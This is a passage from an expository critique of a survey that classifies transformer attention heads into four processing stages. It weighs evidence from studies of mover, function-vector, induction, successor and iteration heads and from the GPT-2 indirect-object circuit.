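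Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, re-implemented this rule to track heads during training, since the original code was not public. They kept the threshold of 10 but renamed the subject heads "mover heads" and the remaining heads "mixture heads". They also take the absolute value of the ratio, so a head with −2.2 from the subject and 0.2 from the relation is a mover head, even though it lowers the right answer's logit. The rule sets no minimum size, so a head with negligible effects of 0.002 and 0.001 is a mixture head, and the "mixture" label doesn't show that a head combines anything important.

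The renaming also causes confusion because the survey uses "mover head" for a family of ICI heads that carry important information, such as names, to the END position. Someone who pooled results by name would treat the two types as one.

### What recall can mean if FFNs hold the facts

According to Chughtai and colleagues, earlier research suggests that the early FFNs look up all known facts about a subject at once and store them at its last token. If so, "Italy" is already in the residual stream at "Colosseum" when a memory head attends there. The head then moves it to END, much as a context head moves "Rome" from a false statement. The residual stream vector there contains both information from the prompt and facts the FFNs added, and the head applies the same computation to both.

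The two parts also seem to develop at different times during training. Ou and colleagues continued training four small models on made-up biographical facts about 50,000 people. In the two GPT-2 models whose heads they tracked, mover heads appeared early in the middle and deeper layers, and their share then levelled off. Performance kept improving, which Ou and colleagues attribute to the lower layers building richer representations of each person. On this reading, heads first learn to fetch facts, and FFNs then get better at supplying them.

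Heads can still contribute knowledge of their own, for example by selecting among stored facts. Chughtai and colleagues found one subject head that extracts "basketball" but not other sports, and another that extracts several kinds of fact about a country, including its currency and cities. The model has learned which stored facts each head's OV circuit passes on.

Heads may also store associations directly. Among their KR entries, Zheng and colleagues include work by Bietti and colleagues on heads as associative memories, in which a head's weight matrix is a weighted sum of outer products. In a simple case, such a matrix has the form

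$$M = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v_i^{\top} u_i$$

where each $v_i$ is a stored input, $u_i$ is the output paired with it and $\alpha_i$ is a weight. If the inputs are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, then multiplying $v_1$ by $M$ gives $\alpha_1 u_1$ and nothing else. A matrix that pairs "France" with "Paris" would then return "Paris" when it receives "France". In that case the head's own weights would hold the fact, and KR would fit in the strictest sense.

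Relation heads fall between knowledge recall and context reading. They attend to "country of" and raise the logits of many countries, though the prompt doesn't list them. When Chughtai and colleagues patched the top few relation heads, performance didn't fall on average, which suggests that these heads don't depend on the subject. This result doesn't show whether the list of countries comes from the heads' weights or from earlier FFNs.

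Researchers could classify heads without locating the knowledge if they defined a KR head as one that raises an answer the prompt doesn't state, and an ICI head as one that raises an answer the prompt does state. Jin and colleagues tested roughly this distinction. Memory heads would stay in KR and context heads in ICI, but subject heads and relation heads would move to KR. The label would then describe where the answer comes from, but little of what the head does.

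### Negative heads

Zheng and colleagues also file negative heads under KR. The source is *Correcting Negative Bias in Large Language Models through Negative Attention Score Alignment* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2024), which studies why models say "no" too often. Yu and colleagues converted questions about general knowledge, mathematics and logic into yes-or-no form and instructed the models to answer yes or no. The models often gave few wrong "yes" answers but missed many correct ones. On one set of mathematics problems, the Mistral model said "yes" to only 16.3% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes".

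To find the heads responsible, Yu and colleagues defined a Negative Attention Score (NAS). For one head on one prompt it is

$$\text{NAS} = \sum_i \left(A_{i,\text{Yes}} + A_{i,\text{No}}\right) \log\frac{A_{i,\text{No}}}{A_{i,\text{Yes}}}$$

where $A_{i,\text{Yes}}$ and $A_{i,\text{No}}$ are the attention weights from position $i$ to the words "Yes" and "No" in the instruction. The sum runs from the end of the instruction to the end of the prompt. The bracket is large when the head attends strongly to the two options, and the logarithm is positive when it favours "No".

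Suppose a head at one position puts a weight of 0.1 on "Yes" and 0.3 on "No". With natural logarithms, that position contributes $0.4 \times \ln 3 \approx 0.44$. Swapping the weights gives −0.44. Weights of 0.01 and 0.03 have the same ratio but give only 0.044. If the head had the original weights at 50 positions, its score would be about 22, so a longer question can raise the score even if the preference for "No" stays the same.

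Yu and colleagues tested four models with seven to eight billion parameters. Over 1,500 questions, the total NAS of all heads correlated with the models' confidence in negative answers, with coefficients from 0.36 to 0.63. The 100 highest-scoring heads overlapped by 74% to 80% across datasets, which suggests that the same heads favour "No" whatever the question.

But the score doesn't reliably measure the bias across models. On the same mathematics problems, Gemma had a higher total NAS than Mistral (159.6 against 115.5), yet it answered "yes" to 83.7% of the questions where that was correct.

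Yu and colleagues then retrained the query and key weights of the high-scoring heads on questions whose answer was always "yes". Mistral's 16.3% rose to 78.2%, but its accuracy only went from 50.1% to 51.2%. Both accuracies are close to chance, so the training mostly changed which answer the model favored. Training randomly chosen heads worked less well, which is some evidence that NAS finds heads that matter.

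None of this shows that negative heads recall knowledge. The survey's explanation in terms of training data is a guess, and Yu and colleagues say that the causes of the bias need further research. They measured attention to a word in the prompt, which fits ICI better. Constant heads and single-letter heads, also listed under KR, fit ICI better too, because they attend to the answer options in multiple-choice questions. All heads learn their weights in training, so a learned preference isn't enough to make a head a KR head.

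### Retrieval heads and the Retrieval Score

Zheng and colleagues list retrieval heads, which can locate specific tokens in a long text, among the ICI heads that identify structure. The usual test is the "needle in a haystack", where researchers place a sentence in a long unrelated document and ask the model about it.

The Retrieval Score is the share of the needle's tokens that a head appears to copy. For each token that the model outputs from the needle, researchers check whether the head's highest attention weight falls on that same token in the document. If the needle has ten tokens, the model reproduces all of them, and the head's highest weight is on the matching token seven times, the head's score is 0.7. Researchers average the score over many documents of different lengths.

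Attention to the right place is good evidence of reading, so the ICI label fits retrieval heads better than most. But induction heads can also get a high Retrieval Score. Once the model has output the first token of the needle, an induction head can find that token in the document and attend to the one after it, which is the next token to copy. Each such step counts towards the score, so an induction head could in principle score 0.9 on the ten-token needle, missing only the first token because the model has not yet output any of the needle to match.

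Zheng and colleagues nevertheless file induction heads under LR. If the same behaviour can qualify a head for both names, its stage depends on which test a researcher ran. The Retrieval Score also measures only attention, so it doesn't show that the head writes the token it attends to or that the model needs the head.

### Positional, rare-word and syntactic heads

The remaining structural and syntactic heads are named for what they attend to. Positional heads attend to tokens based on their position, rare-word heads attend to the least frequent tokens, and syntactic heads attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb's subject or object, or the noun an adjective modifies. Some of these names come from work on encoder models such as BERT.

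As descriptions of attention, these labels fit ICI almost by definition. It is harder to show that a head follows grammar and not something simpler. For example, a hypothetical head that always attends to the preceding token would attend from "mice" to "chased" in "The cat chased mice", and "mice" is the direct object of "chased". In a text with many short sentences like this one, the head would seem to identify direct objects. A researcher would have to compare it with a rule based only on distance, or use sentences such as "The cat chased three very small mice", where the verb does not come directly before its object.

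A head that passes this test has been shown to meet only half of the survey's definition of ICI. An attention pattern is evidence about the QK circuit, but not about whether the OV circuit writes "this is the object" or only copies the word.

Some ICI heads also seem to need knowledge from training. Subword merge heads combine pieces such as "happi" and "ness" into a representation of the whole word, and semantic induction heads pick up relations such as part and whole or category and example. The prompt contains the words, but usually not the meaning of "happiness" or the fact that a wheel is part of a car. As with memory heads, it is unclear whether these heads supply this knowledge or read it from what earlier FFNs have written.

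## The heads filed under reasoning and answer preparation

Zheng and colleagues call latent reasoning (LR) the core of problem solving, while knowledge recalling (KR) and in-context identification (ICI) only gather information for it. LR heads should therefore do something that KR and ICI heads don't.

Many of the best-known LR heads are involved in in-context learning. Zheng and colleagues divide these heads by distinguishing two ways of using the examples in a prompt.

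### Task recognition and task learning

Suppose a prompt contains several film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and ends with an unlabelled one. A model could recognise this as sentiment classification and rely on what it learned in training. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls this task recognition. The model could also learn from the examples which reviews go with which label, which the paper calls task learning.

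If a model uses only task recognition, it doesn't matter which label belongs to which review:

$$p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The model has the examples as pairs on the left and only a list of reviews and a list of labels on the right, but it makes the same prediction for the new review $x_{\text{test}}$ in both cases.

Pan and colleagues separated task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in 16 classification datasets. To measure task recognition, they assigned the usual labels at random, so that "The movie is great" might be followed by "negative". To measure task learning, they replaced the labels with symbols such as 0 and 1 and removed any wording that named the task. They randomly reassigned the symbols for each prompt, so a model could learn what 0 meant only from the examples.

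With random labels, even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 percentage points after eight examples, and larger models did hardly any better. With symbols as labels, small models did poorly, while the largest GPT-3 and OPT models matched their accuracy with correct labels after 16 examples. This is good evidence that the two abilities differ. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, also found that the abilities compete during training, and that models in which they compete more tend to be worse at in-context learning.

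None of this shows which heads are responsible. Pan and colleagues also warn that a model might handle new symbols by matching them to concepts from training, which would make task learning an advanced form of task recognition.

Zheng and colleagues still use the distinction to sort heads. They file function-vector heads under task recognition because these heads identify a task and trigger its execution, and induction heads under task learning because these find patterns in the prompt.

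### Function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied simple tasks such as giving a word's antonym, translating it into French or naming a country's capital. They looked for the heads that carry information about the task as follows:

1. They ran the model on prompts with ten or so correct examples of a task and averaged each head's output at the END position.
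2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent relation between inputs and answers.
3. They ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from step 1, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

Of GPT-J's 448 heads, the ten with the largest average effect were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples. Todd and colleagues summed these heads' average outputs for a task into a single vector, the function vector, and added it to the residual stream at the last token of other prompts, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks.

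| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama 2 (70B), no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures include only questions that the models answered correctly when given ten good examples, so they measure how much of that performance the vector can recover.

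The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence of the form "The word 'x', means", it gave the antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. But adding vectors in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that later layers have to carry out the task. Todd and colleagues conclude that a function vector triggers a task rather than performing it.

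These heads are an odd fit for LR because they read the answers in the examples and pass on information about which task to do, which is close to ICI. If the task is to name a capital, the components that use the heads' output mostly do factual recall, which Zheng and colleagues file under KR.

These heads may not belong under task recognition either. Shuffled prompts still contain all the inputs and answers, so recognition in Pan and colleagues' sense should survive the shuffling. Recognition may account for much of GPT-J's 39.1%. Todd and colleagues selected heads that restore what the model loses when the pairs are shuffled, which sounds more like task learning.

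Pan and colleagues' definitions combine the questions of whether the model needs the example pairs and whether the mapping is new to it. Given "hot, cold" and "big, small", a model needs the pairs to see that the task is antonyms and not synonyms, because both tasks have English adjectives as inputs and answers. But it already knows the antonyms. Zheng and colleagues' label is reasonable if "recognition" means using a mapping learned in training, but doubtful if it means ignoring the pairs.

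### Do the two groups of heads match the two abilities?

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score and a function-vector score. The induction score is measured on repeated random tokens, and is the share of a head's attention that goes to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence. The function-vector score uses Todd and colleagues' method.

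The top 2% of heads by function-vector score and the top 2% by induction score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the two scores were related, since in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads were similarly high for function vectors.

This relation can mislead researchers who ablate heads. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on tasks with ten examples fell more than when they ablated random heads. They then repeated the experiment but left the top function-vector heads intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads that were not top induction heads still lowered it a lot.

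Induction heads mattered for Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning, the drop in prediction error later in a text. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two teams used "in-context learning" for partly different abilities.

These results weaken the case for treating induction heads as the main in-context learners. They provide less evidence about task learning, because 15 of the 19 test tasks came from Todd and colleagues' collection or were variations on it, and many of those tasks use mappings that a model learns in training.

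Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Some heads had high induction scores early in training, which then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no heads change in the other direction. In Zheng and colleagues' scheme, such a head would move from task learning to task recognition during training.

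A more direct test comes from Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*. They scored heads by how their outputs affect the logits of the possible labels. Let $a$ be a head's output at END, let $u_y$ be the column of $W_U$ for label $y$, and let $P$ be the operation that keeps only the part of $a$ lying in the space spanned by the labels' columns. The scores are

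$$\text{TR} = \lVert P a \rVert \qquad\qquad \text{TL} = \frac{\text{average over wrong labels } y' \text{ of } \; a \cdot (u_{y^*} - u_{y'})}{\lVert P a \rVert}$$

where $y^*$ is the correct label. The task recognition score (TR) is high if the head writes strongly in the directions that affect the labels. The task learning score (TL) is high if what it writes there favours the correct label over the wrong ones.

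The following table uses invented numbers for a review whose correct label is "positive". It assumes that the two labels' columns are perpendicular and have length 1.

| Head | Points for "positive" | Points for "negative" | TR score | TL score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Head A makes both labels likely without favoring either, and head B determines which one the model outputs. The TL score ignores the size of a head's contribution, however, so head B would score the same if it added only 0.01 and −0.01.

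Yang and colleagues tested the scores on seven classification datasets, mainly with Llama3-8B. Removing the top 3% of TR heads reduced the share of answers that were one of the allowed labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of TL heads reduced this share by only about 10%, but reduced accuracy by about 30%. So the model without its top TL heads usually still gave an allowed label, but more often the wrong one, as the distinction between recognition and learning predicts.

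Induction heads resembled the task recognition (TR) heads. The top 10% of induction heads corresponded to roughly the top 20% on the TR score but only the top 50% on the task learning (TL) score, and removing them had much the same effect as removing TR heads. This contradicts Zheng and colleagues' classification.

The induction mechanism suggests why. In the film prompt, every label follows "Sentiment:". At the final colon, an induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier colons, which include both "positive" and "negative", so it raises both logits, like head A. To determine which label suits the new review, a head has to use the review itself, and Yang and colleagues found that TL heads attend much more to the new review than TR heads do.

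Removing the TR heads had little effect when the researchers replaced the labels in the examples with arbitrary tokens such as 0 and 1, which fits this account less well. If these heads copied whatever label the examples contain, removing them should have had more effect. Perhaps some of the top TR heads are tied to the original words.

Yang and colleagues use "task recognition" to mean recognising the set of labels, which is narrower than what Todd and colleagues' tasks require. Giving antonyms, for example, has no short list of labels. When Yang and colleagues asked a model to write positive or negative film reviews, steering it with the output of TL heads worked better than steering it with the output of TR heads, the reverse of what they found on classification. "Task recognition" therefore refers to different abilities in different experiments, and moving induction heads to that category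 would correct the survey's entry only for tasks with a fixed set of labels.

### Whether matching a pattern is reasoning

Both groups stay in LR however they are divided, so the question remains whether an induction head reasons. Olsson and colleagues offer some support for saying that it does. They describe the head as performing a basic induction over the prompt, and call the repetition of arbitrary sequences a simple form of learning from examples. A person who sees A followed by B and expects the same next time has drawn an inference that could be wrong.

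The head can reflect how often something has happened. If A was followed by C three times and by B once, and all four matches get equal scores, the head puts three times as much total weight on C as on B. With a suitable OV circuit, it would therefore favour C.

Induction heads search the context and then copy what they find, as do context heads and retrieval heads, which Zheng and colleagues file under in-context identification. If induction counts as reasoning because the head matches content, it is hard to see why context heads and retrieval heads count only as reading.

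Zheng and colleagues add another type, the in-context head, for cases where the new problem differs from the examples. Citing Yu and Ananiadou, they describe a head whose QK circuit compares the END position with each label in the prompt, and whose OV circuit passes on the labels' features in proportion to their similarity to that position. The method is the same, but it allows approximate matches.

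A stricter test would be whether a component produces something that neither the prompt nor a stored association supplies directly. Inferring from two separate statements that Ana is older than Cy would pass, but copying the token that followed A would not. Two of the survey's specialised LR heads seem more likely to pass, because one counts upwards and the other is part of a multi-step computation.

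### Successor heads

A successor head turns "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "3" into "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models, ranging in size from 31 million to at least 12 billion parameters. They tested heads on numerals, number words, days, months, letters and similar sequences. For a token $t$ and a possible successor $s$, the score is

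$$\text{score}(t \to s) = \text{FFN}_1(e_t)\; W_V W_O\; u_s$$

where $e_t$ is the vector that the model starts with for $t$ and $\text{FFN}_1$ is the feed-forward network in the first layer. The score estimates how much the head would raise the logit of $s$ if it attended only to $t$. A head passes for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day, and it counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

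About two-thirds of the tokens are numerals from 1 to 200, going by the list of sequences. A head could therefore qualify by counting numerals even if it fails on days and months, although Gould and colleagues also report scores for each kind of sequence.

They then asked whether the model stores a separate fact for each pair or something more general. They found evidence that the first FFN's output for a token splits roughly into a position and a sequence, so that "February" is something like "second" plus "month". To move to March, a head only has to change the position. As a check, they took positions from Roman numerals, which they had not used to find the split, and combined them with another sequence. The results decoded correctly except for I, V and X, which are also letters. However, the successor head did not always handle these combined vectors correctly.

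The positions also seem to depend partly on the last digit. "2", "32", "February" and "twelve" share a feature, and a small probe trained on numerals to predict this digit was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. But on average, the feature that mattered most for a given last digit was the most important one for only 58.5% of the numerals with that digit.

So successor heads do more than a table of separate pairs would, which makes the case for filing them under LR stronger than it is for induction heads. But they fit Zheng and colleagues' definition badly. That definition places the reasoning in the QK circuit, whereas Gould and colleagues identify these heads entirely from the OV circuit, with a test that works the same way whatever the head attends to. The sequences are also knowledge from training, since no prompt has to state that Tuesday follows Monday, so a successor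 head could count as recalling under the definition of KR.

It also does not solve arithmetic problems in general. Zheng and colleagues accurately describe it as performing "increment operations", but adding 1 to 36 is much simpler than adding 23 to 36.

### Iteration heads and the parity problem

The parity problem asks whether the sum of a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. One can solve it by keeping a running state, which is 0 for even and 1 for odd, and updating it with each digit:

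$$s_t = (s_{t-1} + x_t) \bmod 2$$

This is hard for a transformer that has to answer immediately, because each layer allows only a limited number of steps. If the model writes each state as a token, it can use that state to compute the next one. This is a simple case of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained small transformers to solve such problems, using two layers with one head each and strings of up to 32 digits. They describe a mechanism that works as follows for the string 1101. The four digits occupy positions 1 to 4, and an end-of-input marker occupies position 5. (The calculation leaves out a token that names the task, at the start of the prompt.)

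1. The head in the first layer attends to the end-of-input marker and copies its position, 5.
2. The first FFN subtracts this from the current position and adds 1, which gives the position of the digit to use next.
3. The head in the second layer attends to that position and copies the digit there. The previous state is already in the residual stream, because it is the current token.
4. The second FFN combines the digit with the previous state and predicts the new state.

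| Current position | Previous state | Position of next digit | Digit copied | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (marker) | 0 | 5 − 5 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 − 5 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 − 5 + 1 = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 − 5 + 1 = 4 | 1 | 1 |

The last state is 1, so the sum is odd. Each row is a separate run through the model, and its new state becomes the current token for the next run.

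The attention patterns in the trained models matched this account. They also hardly varied with the digits, as expected if the heads use only positions. Cabannes and colleagues also trained a model to copy strings, then retrained only its second FFN on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy, so the heads that had learned to fetch digits for copying worked just as well for parity, and all the new arithmetic was in the FFN.

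This is strong evidence about where the calculation happens, at least in a model this small. The second FFN infers the next state, although Zheng and colleagues write that an iteration head can "iteratively infer the next intermediate state". The heads find positions and copy what is there, as ICI heads do. Zheng and colleagues come close to saying this in their parity example, where the head identifies the last digit and the model then combines it with the previous state.

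Cabannes and colleagues use "iteration head" for the pattern of weights across both layers. Zheng and colleagues use it only for the second layer's head, and they call the first layer's head a mover head and place it under ICI. Both heads copy information from a position in the prompt, so there is little reason to put them in different stages. None of the survey's four stages covers the FFN that does the arithmetic.

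### Truthfulness heads and the editing test

Zheng and colleagues group several other LR heads under "effective reasoning". Truthfulness heads and accuracy heads are closely associated with true and correct answers, consistency heads with giving the same answer to differently worded questions, and vulnerable heads with mistakes on certain forms of input. These names describe how a head relates to the quality of the answer, not which step of reasoning it performs. A head that recalls a fact or copies a name could also affect whether an answer is true.

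The main source for truthfulness heads is work by Kenneth Li and others on inference-time intervention. The method uses probes to find heads whose outputs distinguish true statements from false ones, then shifts those heads' outputs in the "true" direction while the model writes its answer. Zheng and colleagues report that such edits can improve reasoning.

A probe can't show that the model uses what it detects. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) tests whether a successful edit can show that the model uses these heads to be truthful. The researchers first applied the original intervention to the selected heads and, as a control, to 16 random heads. The results were very different, which seems to support the idea that truthfulness is localised.

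They then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads instead of using the original rule. The best edits at the selected heads worked much better than the original intervention and came close to the best result available. But the best edits at 16 random heads often worked just as well, so the success of editing the selected heads is not evidence that the model's concept of truthfulness is located there.

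This makes sense because later layers read only the sum of what the heads write, so if an edit adds a useful vector to that sum, it may not matter much which head it goes through. Such an edit shows what the rest of the model would do with that vector, not what the head normally writes.

Truthfulness heads may still differ from ordinary heads despite this result, since probes found something in them and the original intervention worked differently there. But neither a probe nor an edit establishes Zheng and colleagues' claim that these heads "help the model infer truthful and correct results". To establish it, researchers would also have to ablate the heads and show that this makes answers less truthful than ablating random heads does, without making the model worse at everything.

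### Coherence and faithfulness heads

Two of the survey's five types of expression preparation (EP) head depend on similar methods. The other three are mixed heads and two types that strengthen the right letter in multiple-choice questions. Zheng and colleagues say that coherence heads, one of the first two types, keep a model's answer in the language of the user's question. However, their table of EP heads lists the output of a coherence head as fluent and coherent text, which is a different job because an answer can be fluent in the wrong language.

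Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Guo and colleagues, on steering models for information retrieval across languages, for accuracy heads, which they place under latent reasoning (LR). They also list it among the studies that train probes to distinguish heads. If the study's accuracy heads and language heads both come from probes on head outputs, their stages depend on what the researchers trained each probe to detect. A probe for correct answers would produce "reasoning" heads and a probe for the right language would produce "expression" heads, even though the evidence for how they work would be of the same kind.

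Ablation could provide better evidence that a head belongs under expression preparation (EP). Suppose a user asks in Spanish for the capital of France. If removing a coherence head made the model answer correctly but in English, the head would matter for expressing the answer but not for finding it. If the answer also became wrong, the EP label would be harder to defend.

Some heads that Zheng and colleagues file outside expression preparation (EP) can also affect the language of an answer. When Todd and colleagues added the English-to-French function vector to GPT-J, the model completed "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours", and in another case it went on to translate the whole sentence. The heads that produce this vector would then count as latent reasoning (LR) for identifying the translation task and as EP for setting the language.

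Faithfulness heads are even harder to interpret. A chain of thought is faithful if its written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Zheng and colleagues describe these heads as strongly associated with faithfulness, and say that increasing their activation brings the written reasoning closer to the internal process. They give no figure for the improvement, and the title of the 2024 paper they cite, *On the Difficulty of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* by Tanneru and colleagues, suggests a less optimistic conclusion.

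Even a clear improvement in faithfulness would leave the heads' job uncertain. Faithfulness depends on how a whole text relates to the computation behind it, while a head writes one vector at a time. If researchers measure faithfulness by deleting some of the written steps and checking whether the answer changes, an edit could raise the score by making the model rely more on those steps, without making them a better description of anything the model did before. Editing random heads would be a useful control here too, because an edit to almost any head might have the same effect.

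### Why there are few heads for preparing answers

Few EP heads are known partly because researchers are interested in how models use context, and probably also because of the tasks they choose. According to the survey, datasets for studying mechanisms tend to simplify the answer from a paragraph to a single token. A model that only has to produce "Paris" or "Tuesday" doesn't need to plan a sentence or choose a tone, so these experiments give researchers little chance to find heads that do such things.

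Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model may skip EP on simple tasks, and successor heads show how this could happen. If a successor head attends to "Monday" and directly raises the logit of "Tuesday", a single addition to the residual stream both determines the answer and prepares its output, so there may be no separate EP step to skip.

Longer answers would be a better place to look for expression preparation (EP) heads, especially when the same content can be worded in different ways. Researchers could ask for the same fact in two languages, or as a sentence and as a table entry, and look for heads whose removal changes only the form of the answer. Without such a comparison, the shortage of known EP heads could mean that few exist, or that most experiments have used tasks that don't require them.

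## Two tasks followed through the four stages

The stages describe an order of work, so a whole circuit tests them better than a single head does. Besides the parity problem, Zheng and colleagues reinterpret two circuits using their four stages. GPT-2 Small uses one to identify who receives something in a sentence, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, uses the other to answer multiple-choice questions.

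### Finding the indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification, the task of predicting the next word in prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A simple rule solves it: find the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 Small does roughly this, using 26 of its 144 heads.

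They measured performance by the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 prompts with random names, places and objects, it averaged 3.56, and "Mary" had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. But the average probability of "Mary" was only 49%. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$), so most of the remaining probability must go to other words. The logit difference therefore measures whether the model picks the right name, but not how it knows that a name should come next. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the same task as a benchmark, reports only 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 Small, perhaps because it also counts other words as wrong answers.

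Wang and colleagues introduced path patching in this study and used it to work backwards from the logits. Jin and colleagues later used the same method to choose which heads to remove. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with its output on a version of the sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Ben gave a drink to", and measured how much the logit difference changed.

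To measure one head's effect on a later head, they fed the first head's changed output only into the later head's query, key or value, then ran the rest of the model normally.

This search found the name mover heads first. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, and worked back in the same way to the earliest layers. The table lists the circuit's heads roughly in the order the model runs them. Layer numbers start at 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth of twelve layers.

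| Layer.head | Head type | Role in the original study | Stage in the survey's catalogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and signal its position | ICI |
| 2.2, 4.11 | Previous token | Copy information about "John" to the next word, "went" | ICI |
| 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Induction | At the second "John", attend to "went" and signal the position of the first "John" | LR |
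| 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | At END, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from "John" | LR |
| 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Name mover | At END, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit | ICI |
| 10.7, 11.10 | Negative name mover | At END, attend to names and lower their logits | ICI |
| 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Backup name mover | Copy names to the output if the name movers fail | ICI |

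### What the heads pass on

The name movers write the answer. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", and the more they attend to a name, the more they raise its logit. Wang and colleagues also simulated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

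The name movers attend to "Mary" because of the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John). When Wang and colleagues patched these heads, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The S-inhibition heads send two signals to the name movers' queries, one about which name to avoid and one about which position to avoid. To separate the signals, the researchers patched in outputs from sentences where one or both were reversed or random. The results roughly fit

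$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

where $P$ is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and $T$ is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. With only the position reversed, the formula gives −2.31 + 0.99 = −1.32. The measured value was −0.99, so the model favoured "John" even though the name signal was correct.

The position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching these heads with outputs that pointed to the wrong position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Patching in outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. In this task, the induction heads therefore point to an earlier position, although they copy the next token when the text repeats random tokens. Wang and colleagues did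 not work out how the induction heads produce the position signal.

### How much the circuit explains

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell by 0.46, to 87% of its value in the full model.

That figure is less conclusive than it sounds, because a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came even closer to the full model, with a gap of only 0.1. The researchers therefore added a test of completeness, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contained everything the model uses, both should get worse by the same amount. For most sets of heads they roughly did, but a search for bad cases found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original 3.56. Parts of the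 model outside the circuit can evidently make up for much of the loss when heads in the circuit are removed.

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads, called backup name movers, took over. The researchers arbitrarily kept eight of these heads, whose behaviour varied. Four resembled name movers, but one copied mainly "John".

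The circuit analysis also left out FFNs. Removing all FFNs after the first layer took the logit difference to −1.1, so the model gave "John" the higher logit. The circuit describes how heads move information when the FFNs are intact.

The account still made a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by identifying the name that occurs only once, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model incorrectly ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead.

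### The survey's four steps

Zheng and colleagues retell this circuit using a version of the prompt in which John buys flowers:

1. In KR, subject and relation heads attend to "Mary" and "bought flowers for", and the model recalls that the answer should be a person's name.
2. In ICI, a duplicate head detects that "John" occurs more than once, and a name mover head moves both names to the END position.
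3. In a mixture of ICI and LR, previous-token and induction heads attend to "John", and an inhibition head lowers its logit.
4. In EP, an amplification head raises the logit for "Mary".

Zheng and colleagues take the heads in the KR step from outside this circuit, citing Chughtai and colleagues, who studied factual recall mainly in Pythia-2.8b. The introduction to that study mentions the flowers sentence to point out that Wang and colleagues explained how the model picks the right name but not how it knows the answer should be a name. It's plausible that some heads in GPT-2 Small respond to "flowers for" by raising the logits of names, but neither study shows this. Wang and colleagues' method would probably miss such heads, because its comparison sentences, which use three other names, still call for a name. The KR label also conflicts with the survey's own catalogue, which lists these heads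 under ICI.

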